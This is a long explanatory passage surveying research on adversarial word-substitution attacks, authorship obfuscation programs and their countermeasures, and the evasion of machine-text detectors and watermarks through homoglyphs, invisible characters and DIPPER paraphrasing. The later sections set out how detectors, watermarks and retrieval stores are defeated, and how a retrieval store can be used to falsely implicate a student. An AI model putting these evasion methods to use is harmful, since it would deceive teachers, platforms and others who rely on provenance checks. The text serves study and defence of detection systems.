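No replacement for "demonstrate" brings the score below 0.5, so the program uses "show", which lowers it most. Both remaining candidates for "clearly" change the verdict. "Plainly" gives the lower score, but suppose the similarity check rates "obviously" closer to the original, at 0.95 against 0.93. The program then chooses "obviously" and stops at "The results obviously show significant improvements", which scores 0.48. The detector has now scored 11 texts: the original, six with a word deleted and four with a replacement.

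TextFooler makes n + 1 queries to rank the words in a text of n words, then one more for each candidate replacement that passes the checks. Against a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, it averaged 1,134 queries on film reviews averaging 215 words. At that rate, a 200-word text would need about 1,050 queries, with 201 to rank the words and about 850 to test replacements. Across all their datasets, Jin and colleagues found roughly two to eight queries per word, or 400 to 1,600 for 200 words.

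An attacker can easily run a thousand queries on a downloaded detector. The operator of an online detector might notice a thousand almost identical submissions, or could return only a verdict, so that an attacker could not rank words by small changes in the score. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, showed that hiding the score is not a complete defence. Their attack uses only the predicted label and searches for the misclassified version closest in meaning to the original.

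Attackers who could not query the target had less success. Two older networks still correctly labelled about 85% of the film reviews that Jin and colleagues had rewritten to fool BERT, compared with about 90% of the original reviews.

### Better candidates

PWWS, a method from Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and ranks words differently. Because an influential word may have no useful synonym, PWWS first finds the best replacement for every word. It then weights the fall in the score from that replacement by the word's saliency, which is the fall when an unknown token replaces the word. This uses more queries at the start. A 200-word text with an average of five synonyms per word would need about 1,200 queries before the first permanent change.

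PWWS also replaces names with other names of the same type, such as one place name with another. Ren and colleagues describe this as a slight change in meaning, but in a news report it could make a true statement false.

A fixed list of synonyms ignores context, so it may offer "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead hides the word and uses BERT to predict replacements that fit the sentence. It can also insert extra words. Because a word that fits may still change the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", BAE also needs a similarity check.

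*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to suggest replacement words while leaving the original word in the input. If "cat" is missing from "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in, BERT is more likely to suggest a word close to it in meaning. The suggestions can still include antonyms, so for sentiment classifiers the team removed these with a separate word list.

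Li and colleagues compared three of these attacks on a BERT film-review classifier that had been right 90.9% of the time:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic search (Alzantot and colleagues) | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The figures for genetic search come from only 50 reviews. All of the results are now mainly of historical interest because the targets were small sentiment or topic classifiers from the 2010s. The results do not show how often the same attacks would succeed against a current machine-text detector. An average over both classes can also hide a large difference between them. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news as fake but much harder to do the reverse, and someone evading a detector needs to cause only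 one of the two kinds of error.

Word replacements suggested by a language model may also be less useful against detectors that measure word probabilities, because the most natural replacement is often a highly probable word.

### What human readers found

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that many of the reported successes should not count. They proposed four kinds of constraint on an attack, and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

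- **Meaning:** changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar:** changing "compare" to "compares" breaks this one.
- **Overlap:** the attack may change only a limited number of characters, which matters most when it uses misspellings.
- **Non-suspicion:** the result must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but is obviously not Shakespeare.

Not every attack has to meet all four. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) later used the same list to define a realistic attack on text.

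Morris and colleagues checked the output of TextFooler and the genetic attack and found that both often changed a sentence's meaning or introduced grammatical errors. TextFooler, for example, turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree". About 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. People could also tell TextFooler's altered sentences from real ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

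Earlier human studies had been much more favourable. Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler's film-review sentences a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1, and 92% of the sentences kept the same sentiment label. Morris and colleagues thought the wording of the question explained much of the difference. They asked directly about meaning, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning.

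Automatic similarity scores had the same weakness. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that the version of BAE that both replaced and inserted words scored higher on similarity than the version that only replaced them. But people rated its output as less natural and were less likely to recognise the original sentiment.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They added a grammar checker and used human ratings to set new similarity thresholds, including a minimum cosine similarity of 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. The stricter attack produced text that people generally agreed had kept its meaning, but it rarely worked:

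| Target task | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, stricter version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on how far a replacement word could differ from the original had the greatest effect. When the researchers removed only that limit, success on IMDB reviews rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. Many of the original successes therefore depended on words that were not close synonyms. HotFlip's 2% success rate with whole words was an earlier sign of this.

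Looser constraints had also made TextFooler's search method look better than it was. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both attacks, the older genetic search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

The criticism applies somewhat differently to authorship models and machine-text detectors. If an attack turns a film review from praise into complaint, the review should receive a new sentiment label, so a classifier that changes its label has made no mistake. But an essay written by a language model is still machine-written after a program swaps in the wrong synonym. If the detector labels it human, the detector is wrong, though the essay may no longer be usable to the attacker. Morris and colleagues noted a related exception, that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label for a classifier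 that dates English prose.

Better replacement words could recover some of the lost success. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler and a success rate above 90%, but acknowledges that some of its replacements were not synonyms. Morris and colleagues thought their results showed only that BERT was fairly robust to careful synonym substitution. They left open how well it would withstand whole-sentence paraphrases that preserved meaning and grammar.

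## Programs that hide an author, and models that see through them, 2016 to 2022

The participants in Brennan and colleagues' experiment had to work out for themselves how to disguise their writing. Some of the same researchers then built Anonymouth, a program that picks out an author's most distinctive writing habits and suggests changes, which the author has to make by hand. *A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight of the ten people who tried Anonymouth hid their authorship. From 2016 onwards, most research was on programs that rewrite the text themselves.

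### The PAN competitions

PAN, a series of competitions in forensic text analysis, asked teams in 2016, 2017 and 2018 to build programs that hide a text's author. Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, judge these programs by three criteria. The obfuscated text should be "safe" (nobody can attribute it to its author), "sound" (it paraphrases the original) and "sensible" (it is well formed and doesn't look altered).

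Software measured safety. According to PAN's *Author Masking*, the official task description, participants graded samples of the rewritten texts for soundness and sensibleness.

For safety, Potthast and colleagues ran seven obfuscators against 44 authorship verification programs from earlier PAN competitions. In previous years the organisers had averaged the share of each verifier's correct answers that an obfuscator reversed. That gave as much credit for fooling a poor verifier as a good one, and anyone could have inflated a score by submitting several copies of a weak verifier. Under the 2018 rules, an obfuscator that makes verifier v wrongly reject a same-author pair d earns

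effectiveness(v) × coverage(v) × unambiguity(d).

Effectiveness is 2 × accuracy − 1, or zero if that is negative, so a verifier that only guesses has an effectiveness of zero. Coverage falls when other verifiers make the same mistakes. Unambiguity is the share of verifiers, weighted by the first two quantities, that solved the problem before the rewrite. For example, a verifier with 80% accuracy has an effectiveness of 0.6. If one other verifier behaves almost identically, its coverage is about 0.5. Fooling the first verifier on a problem with an unambiguity of 0.7 then gains the obfuscator about 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 points. The obfuscator loses the same amount if its rewrite turns a wrong answer into a right one.

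The three systems that ranked highest on this score worked in quite different ways:

- **Simplification** expands all contractions, or contracts all expansions, depending on which form is more common in the text. It also deletes many parentheses and linking phrases, and swaps in synonyms.
- **Averaging** measures features such as sentence length and the ratio of punctuation to words, then moves each one towards the average for a whole collection of texts. It may split or merge sentences, or change "!" to "!!".
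- **Translation** puts the text through German and French and back into English.

None of the three uses an attribution model, so none can check whether its changes have worked. A more conservative entry from 2018 used 20 rules, such as replacing "in fact" with "actually", and changed very little. In general, the systems that made few changes left too much of the author's style in place to fool most verifiers, while those that made more changes produced text that was hard to read.

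### Mutant-X

Mutant-X, the program that Mahmood and colleagues introduced, consults an attribution model throughout. It needs only the model's scores, so it is a black-box attack with queries, and it uses the same kind of genetic search as Alzantot and colleagues' attack on film-review classifiers. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a population that contains only the original document.
2. Make several altered copies of each document in the population. Each copy replaces a small random selection of words with words that have similar vectors. Mahmood and colleagues adjusted the vectors for sentiment, so that the nearest neighbours of "good" include "solid" but not "bad".
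3. Cross some of the documents: cut two of them at the same point and exchange their second halves.
4. Score every document for fitness, keep the best few and discard the rest.
5. Repeat until the model attributes a document to somebody else, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

The program runs the whole search many times and returns the successful version closest in meaning to the original.

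The fitness of a rewrite x of a document A is

F(x, A) = 1 / [αC(x) + (1 − α)(1 − M(x, A))].

C(x) is the model's confidence that the original author wrote x. M(x, A) is a METEOR score, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. It is based on matching words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and is lower when the word order differs. The weight α sets how much evading the model matters compared with preserving meaning.

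Suppose one rewrite has C = 0.40 and M = 0.60, and another has C = 0.30 and M = 0.40. With α = 0.5, their fitness scores are 2.50 and 2.22, so the first ranks higher even though the model gives its author a higher confidence score. With α = 0.8, the scores are 2.50 and 2.78, so the second ranks higher.

Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X on blog posts and on the essays and reports that Brennan and colleagues had collected. These are the results against a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote:

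| System | Fall in accuracy, essays, 5 candidates | METEOR | Fall in accuracy, blogs, 10 candidates | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 7.0 points | 0.45 | 23.7 points | 0.34 |
| Simplification | 30.3 points | 0.36 | 35.0 points | 0.38 |
| Translation | 10.0 points | 0.39 | 29.1 points | 0.34 |
| Mutant-X | 64.0 points | 0.54 | 39.5 points | 0.51 |

The comparison favours Mutant-X in two ways. Mutant-X could query the model that judged the result, which the PAN systems could not do. METEOR also deducts points for reordering, which is very common in translation but never results from replacing single words. The 64-point fall, from 87% to 23%, also comes from a small test. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 documents, and one of the five authors had only one document in it.

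Many of the replacements were harmless, such as "unattainable" for "impossible", but others changed the meaning or broke the grammar. "If this is a fact" became "If this is a hunch", a "reputation management toolbox" became a "wrench", and "a group of women" became "a organization of women".

### A4NT and ParChoice

A4NT, a 2018 system that also relies on a classifier, trains a neural network to rewrite text from one class of author in the style of another, for example to make a woman's writing pass as a man's. *UID as a Guiding Metric for Automated Authorship Obfuscation* (Abegg, 2023) explains that a classifier for the target style guides these changes. The rewriting network and the classifier form a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce output that the other cannot distinguish from real examples.

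A4NT does most of its computation during training, whereas Mutant-X runs a new search for every document. Training requires a lot of text in both styles, which someone with only a few documents may not have. Mahmood and colleagues say that A4NT worked reasonably well for hiding age but failed to preserve meaning when hiding an individual author's identity, particularly in long documents.

In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) found a similar weakness in three networks that encode a sentence in a supposedly style-free form and then regenerate it in a new style. The networks kept the meaning only when they reproduced the sentence unchanged.

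ParChoice first generates variants of a sentence using grammar rules, lists of equivalent phrases, synonyms and typing errors. "John saw Mary" can become "Mary was seen by John", and "Did John see Mary?" can become "Is it true that John saw Mary?" The program combines these options in every possible way, so a sentence with two grammatical forms, three phrasings and four synonyms has 24 versions. A classifier that the writer controls then picks the version closest to the target style.

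ParChoice kept the meaning better than Mutant-X did, but its rules treat "should" and "must" as interchangeable, which would matter in an allegation about what a company had to do. With five candidate authors, it successfully impersonated another author up to 75% of the time. Mutant-X hid authors more often than ParChoice alone, and using one after the other worked best.

Gröndahl and Asokan also distinguished four levels of access an author might have:

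| | Same training texts as the investigator | Different training texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same type of model** | query access | architecture access |
| **Different type of model** | data access | surrogate access |

They call surrogate access the most realistic of the four, although it is the weakest. A whistleblower does not know which software an employer will use and cannot query it.

### When the investigator uses a different model

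Mahmood and colleagues took the essays that Mutant-X had rewritten to fool the random forest and gave them to other models:

| Model used to identify the author | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The random forest that guided Mutant-X | 87% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, same features | 90% | 90% |
| Random forest, expanded features | 77% | 63% |
| Support vector machine, expanded features | 63% | 73% |
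| Neural network using word vectors | 73% | 77% |
| Vote among several models | 93% | 90% |

Only one of the other models lost much accuracy. The two increases are only a few documents each and are probably noise. An investigator who happened to use a support vector machine would have identified the authors as easily as if they had not tried to hide.

According to Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, this happens because each model gives weight to different features. An obfuscator is guided by the score of its own model, so it mainly changes the features that affect that score. The random forest in their experiments relied most on features such as the frequency of the letter "a" and of the word "is", while a support vector machine trained on the same measurements relied on "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". When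 Mutant-X rewrote essays for the random forest, it hardly altered the share of prepositions, articles and punctuation, so much of the evidence that another model might use remained.

Text altered to fool one model can fail even against a retrained copy of that model. Training a random forest involves random choices, so two forests trained on the same texts differ slightly. When Haroon and colleagues used one forest to guide Mutant-X, retrained forests misattributed only 28.2% of the resulting texts. Gröndahl and Asokan had also found that such changes often failed against a retrained copy of the same model.

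Haroon and colleagues therefore replaced the single model with an ensemble. They trained ten simple classifiers, each on 30 features drawn at random from the full set of several hundred, and had them vote. To win the vote, a rewrite has to change many kinds of feature at once. The team also stopped Mutant-X from quitting at the first success, so that it kept looking for stronger disguises. They then tested the rewritten texts on eleven attribution models, with five candidate authors:

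| Model guiding Mutant-X | Average share misattributed, all 11 models | The same, leaving out the guiding model and its retrained copies | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 18.3% | 11% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 21.7% | 21% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 38.0% | 35% | 0.36 |

Haroon and colleagues call the first of these averages the attack success rate, but they count every rewritten text that a model gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the rewriting.

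Attacking the ensemble clearly helped, even against JGAAP, a public attribution program with its own features. JGAAP misattributed 34% of the texts guided by the ensemble, compared with 24% of those guided by the random forest. But an average misattribution rate of 38% is still poor protection, especially since an investigator can run several models and compare the answers. Results also varied widely, from 61% misattributed by the support vector machine to 16% by logistic regression, and the writer can't know which to expect. The lower METEOR score suggests that the broader disguise also lost some of the original meaning.

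Contrary to what Haroon and colleagues expected, ensembles whose members often disagreed produced disguises that transferred less well. The researchers think this is because disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence even when it is right, and Mutant-X uses that confidence to measure whether its changes are working.

Another way to avoid the problem is to work without an attribution model. The method in *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019) compares the letter sequences in a text with those in the author's other writing, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of frequencies differ. It searches for the paraphrase that makes the text different enough from that writing while reducing its quality as little as possible. The rewritten texts defeated several verification methods, including unmasking, which Kacmarcik and Gamon had used to test their own disguise.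 Later systems, such as *JAMDEC* (2024), use a language model to generate the new wording.

### Recognising that a text is disguised

So far the investigator has assumed that the text is unaltered. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) asked whether an investigator could tell that a program had altered it. They expected the altered text to be less "smooth", because a replacement such as "wrench" for "toolbox" is improbable in its context. By contrast, machine-text detectors that use word probabilities look for text that is too predictable.

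Their detector works in three stages. A language model, either BERT or GPT-2, gives each word a probability or rank. The program then summarises these values in one of two ways. It either counts how many fall into each range, or sorts them, plots the curve and passes the picture to an image-recognition network. Finally, a classifier labels the text as original or obfuscated. The team tested 160 combinations of language model, summary and classifier on the output of Mutant-X and the simplification and averaging systems from PAN.

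The table gives the best combination for each set of texts. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were obfuscated, recall is the share of obfuscated texts that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

| Obfuscated texts in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays, all | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Essays, only those that fooled an attribution model | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
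| Blogs, all | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Blogs, only those that fooled an attribution model | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The texts that fooled an attribution model were easier to detect as altered. Changes large enough to hide the author also tend to be noticeable.

The average F1 of 0.87 somewhat overstates the detectors' performance because it uses the best of 160 combinations on each set, and a different one won each time. Half of the combinations scored 0.72 or less. The essay set with the highest score contained only 30 obfuscated texts. The average also hides large differences between the obfuscators. On the essays, the detectors' average error rate was 7% for simplification, 48% for averaging and 72% for Mutant-X, so a writer who used Mutant-X would have escaped notice much more often than the average F1 suggests.

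False alarms also limit the detector's usefulness. About one text in ten in the blog tests was obfuscated, and the last row of the table implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the originals. If only one blog post in a thousand were obfuscated, it would raise about 25 false alarms for every obfuscated post it caught, so it would be of little use for searching the internet for people in hiding. It would be more useful to an employer with a single anonymous letter, because the writer of such a letter has an obvious reason to disguise it.

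An investigator who detects that a text has been disguised has reason to distrust an ordinary attribution model and try one built for such text, though detection alone does not identify the author.

### Training the attribution model on disguised text

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) built such a model in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*. Anyone who can run an obfuscator can apply it to the candidate authors' known writing and train a model on the result, which is a form of adversarial training. The model then learns what each person's writing looks like after the program has altered it. Developers of machine-text detectors have used the same approach.

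Zhai and colleagues took 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers and trained a random forest on 80 posts per person. They tested it on the other 20, both in their original form and after Mutant-X or the PAN simplification system had altered them. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Training texts | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after simplification | Accuracy after Mutant-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
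| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplified | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Rewritten by Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both kinds of obfuscated text | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Both kinds and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Before retraining, the model still identified the right blogger for about half of the obfuscated posts. An investigator who knew that the writer had used Mutant-X could retrain the model and raise the figure to 75.7%, almost as high as for undisguised writing. An investigator who knew only that the writer had used one of the two programs would do nearly as well, at 69.0% for Mutant-X and 63.9% for simplification.

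Adversarial training was much less useful when it used the wrong obfuscation program. The model trained on simplified posts reached 57.3% accuracy on Mutant-X's output, which was better than no adversarial training. The model trained on Mutant-X's output reached 48.5% on simplified posts, slightly below the untreated model's 50.7%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on obfuscated text always tends to help, which is true of the two cases on average but not of the second. The model trained on everything was also about ten points less accurate on ordinary posts, so an investigator would do better to check for obfuscation first and then choose a model.

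A published obfuscator is therefore risky to use if investigators can download it too. With Mutant-X, an investigator may even be able to identify the writer without retraining a model. In the 2019 tests with five authors, every rewritten text that the random forest attributed to author 1 was by author 3, and every one it attributed to author 3 was by author 1. An investigator who knew this pattern could have used the wrong attribution to identify the real author.

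Random paraphrasing offers some protection. Gröndahl and Asokan found that adversarial training defeated ParChoice when the program chose paraphrases to match a target style, but not when it chose them at random. Random choice also requires no guess about the investigator's model. But the writer gives up the guidance that made these programs effective, and has no particular reason to expect random changes to remove the habits that reveal who wrote the text.

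Zhai and colleagues tested a case that favours the investigator, who had a list of 15 people that included the true author, and 80 posts by each person. They did not test cases where the author might not be on the list.

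## Character tricks, paraphrasing and the dispute over whether detection is possible, 2019 to 2024

Mutant-X and competing methods replaced words to hide a human author's identity. Hiding that a language model wrote a text can require much smaller changes, because some machine-text detectors fail when every word reads the same and only its underlying characters change.

### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

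A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but is stored as a different code. For example, the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look identical in most fonts.

A detector processes text as numbers rather than letter shapes. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from ordinary text, where Latin and Cyrillic letters almost never mix inside a word. Replacing one letter of a common word with a Cyrillic lookalike can therefore break what is normally a single token into several rare fragments. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, have a similar effect because the tokenizer still has to encode them, even though they take up no room on the screen.

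Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, trace homoglyph attacks on detectors back to work by Max Wolff in 2020 and Rinaldo Gagiano's team in 2021. Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, tested them on seven detectors and explained why they work on each type:

- **Word probabilities.** The altered text has more tokens, and each is less probable, so the passage looks unpredictable and therefore human. In one example, replacing 10% of the characters changed about 70% of the tokens.
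- **Trained classifiers.** RoBERTa turns the strange tokens into vectors unlike any it met in training. When Creo and Pudasaini plotted the vectors of academic abstracts, the original human and machine texts formed two separate groups. The altered versions formed a third, with human and machine texts mixed together.
- **Watermarks.** In a common scheme, each token determines which words are on the "green" list for the next one. A changed token is no more likely than chance to be green, and it also produces the wrong list for the token after it.

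The watermark detector counts green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share expected by chance. If γ is 0.5 and 150 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 7, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. If the attack brings the count down to 104, z is about 0.6 and the evidence is gone.

Creo and Pudasaini measured success by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between verdict and truth. With TP and FP for the machine and human texts that a detector flags, and FN and TN for the machine and human texts that it passes,

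MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth. Each of the five datasets contained 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. The mean MCC fell from 0.64 on the original texts to 0.17 when 5% of characters were replaced, and to −0.01 when all replaceable characters were.

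That last figure doesn't mean that every machine text escaped. Creo and Pudasaini altered the human texts as well, and MCC drops to zero whenever a detector gives everything the same verdict, whichever verdict that is. Their results for student essays show the difference:

| Characters replaced | Machine essays flagged by Binoculars | By Ghostbuster | By DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 95% | 11% |
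| 5% | 10% | 76% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| All possible | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Ghostbuster is a classifier that uses word probabilities from several weak language models. Heavy letter replacement made Ghostbuster and DetectGPT flag nearly every essay, including those written by humans. A student who swapped every possible letter would have evaded Binoculars but been flagged by the other two. The first row also shows that DetectGPT, at the threshold its software used, hardly worked on these essays even before any letters were replaced.

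The attack needs only a simple script, but it is easy to undo. A detector can convert look-alike characters to standard letters before scoring the text, though Creo and Pudasaini point out that Greek symbols have legitimate uses in scientific articles. Researchers tested this kind of cleaning later.

Evasion also works in languages other than English. *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* tested ten evasion methods against 37 detectors in 11 languages, and every method helped some texts evade detection in every language.

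### DIPPER

Paraphrasing changes the words themselves, so cleaning up the characters does not reverse it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built to evade detectors. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, while most earlier paraphrasers handled one sentence at a time. It can merge, split and reorder sentences, and it takes the surrounding text into account.

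The training data came from foreign novels with more than one English translation. Two translators' versions of a paragraph have the same meaning in different words, which makes them natural paraphrases. The team prepared the examples in four steps:

1. Match the sentences in one translation to those in the other.
2. Choose a run of matching sentences and shuffle their order in one version.
3. Measure how much the two versions differ in vocabulary and in word order, and write both measurements at the start of the example as numbers.
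4. Train the model to turn the shuffled version into the other translation, given the two numbers and the surrounding text.

After training on 6.3 million such pairs, DIPPER could paraphrase according to the numbers it was given. A user can therefore choose how much it changes the wording and how much it changes the order. This suits an attacker, who wants to change the text only enough to evade a detector.

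Krishna and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, continue passages from Wikipedia. They paraphrased each continuation once, without consulting any detector. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Detector | Original text | Mildest paraphrase | Strongest paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
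| GPTZero (commercial) | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

DetectGPT's fall from 70.3% to 4.6% corresponds to an attack success rate of at least 93%. But GPT-2 XL was a favourable case for that detector. DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of unaltered text from the larger model OPT-13B and, at 1% false positives, none from GPT-3.5, so the attack had little detection to defeat.

How well DIPPER appears to preserve meaning depends on the test. Krishna and colleagues counted a paraphrase as faithful if its automatic similarity score was above the average for pairs of human translations, and 94.3% of the strongest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's text passed. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues asked people to rate DIPPER's paraphrases of 20 other passages on a scale from 1 to 5. About 70% of the ratings were 4 or 5, but only 35% were 5, and a 4 allowed for small factual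 differences. That would be good enough for spam, but a student or journalist would have to check the result.

### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the company that runs a language model stores everything the model generates. When someone submits a suspect text, a search program finds the most similar stored output and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Since a paraphrase keeps the content, it should still match its source.

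The team tried a search that compared vectors representing meaning, and BM25, an older keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. BM25 worked better. On answers to questions written by GPT-2 XL, it matched 97.8% of the strongest paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 87.7% for the vectors and 55.8% for the watermark. The store held only 3,000 texts. With 15 million, BM25 found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books but only 80.4% in the style of Wikipedia, down from 90.0% with a store of one million. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and needed about 50 words to work well.

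Storing the output would be cheap, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month in 2023, or five terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. Access is a bigger problem, because each company can search only its own store. Nobody has a store of the output from models that people download and run themselves, so an attacker can use one of those.

The store also holds users' private conversations. Even a service that answers only "yes" or "no" could reveal whether the model had produced a particular text for someone else. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and capping the number of searches. These limits would also stop an attacker from testing one paraphrase after another, but they would leave a wrongly accused student unable to run the check independently.

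### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing weakened both the watermark and the store. They had OPT-13B generate watermarked 300-token news passages, then paraphrased them with DIPPER up to five times, each time using the previous output. The watermark's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round and to below 20% after five. The store still worked after one round, but its accuracy fell below 60% after five.

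Paraphrasing reduced the quality of the text moderately. A language model could answer 95.5% of questions about the content of the paraphrased passages, against 97% with the originals. Krishna and colleagues had avoided repeated paraphrasing because they expected the meaning to drift too far. Human ratings give some support both to that concern and to the view that the loss was moderate. They varied from round to round, and the average for preserved content was lowest in the fifth round, at 3.7 out of 5.

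Attackers who could query the detector did even better by choosing whichever of the five versions scored lowest, which reduced the watermark's detection rate to 4% on text from a smaller model. Later attackers used the detector's score to train the paraphraser itself.

A simpler, sentence-by-sentence paraphraser lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598 on GPT-2 text. OpenAI's older RoBERTa detector was much more resistant, and its detection rate fell only from 100% to about 92%. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that some trained detectors did well because they had seen the same human news articles in training. If so, the result may overstate their resistance to paraphrasing.

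They also showed that checking text against a store of past outputs can incriminate innocent people. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The company would automatically save the paraphrase, and a later search would match the original essay to it. The attack worked every time they tried it.

### A ceiling on every detector

These experiments concern particular detectors, and someone might always build a better one. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that would apply to any detector.

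Suppose that human writing follows a probability distribution H, which gives every possible text s some probability, and that machine writing follows another, M. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ × the sum over all texts of |M(s) − H(s)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that M and H give to any one set of texts. In an invented world with only three texts, the probabilities might be:

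| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so TV is 0.2.

The limit follows in three steps:

1. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under M, and its false positive rate is the probability under H. By the definition of TV, the detection rate can be at most the false positive rate plus TV.
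2. Plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, inside a square with sides of length 1. The area under this curve is the AUROC.
3. The curve cannot go above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top of the square. The space left over above the line is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are both 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2.

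Subtracting the triangle from the square gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a distance of 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The first step also limits the detection rate at 1% false positives, which matters more to anyone accused:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
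| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the two kinds of writing hardly overlap.

The mathematics is sound, but it predicts how real detectors will perform only if better language models write more like people, so that the total variation distance between machine and human text shrinks over time. Nobody can measure this distance for real text because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues offered two pieces of indirect evidence that it shrinks. Larger networks came closer to an artificial language of three-token sequences. When the team reduced the whole vocabulary to five groups of tokens, larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to human web pages. Merging tokens hides most of the differences a detector could use, so this second test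 is little help in estimating the full distance.

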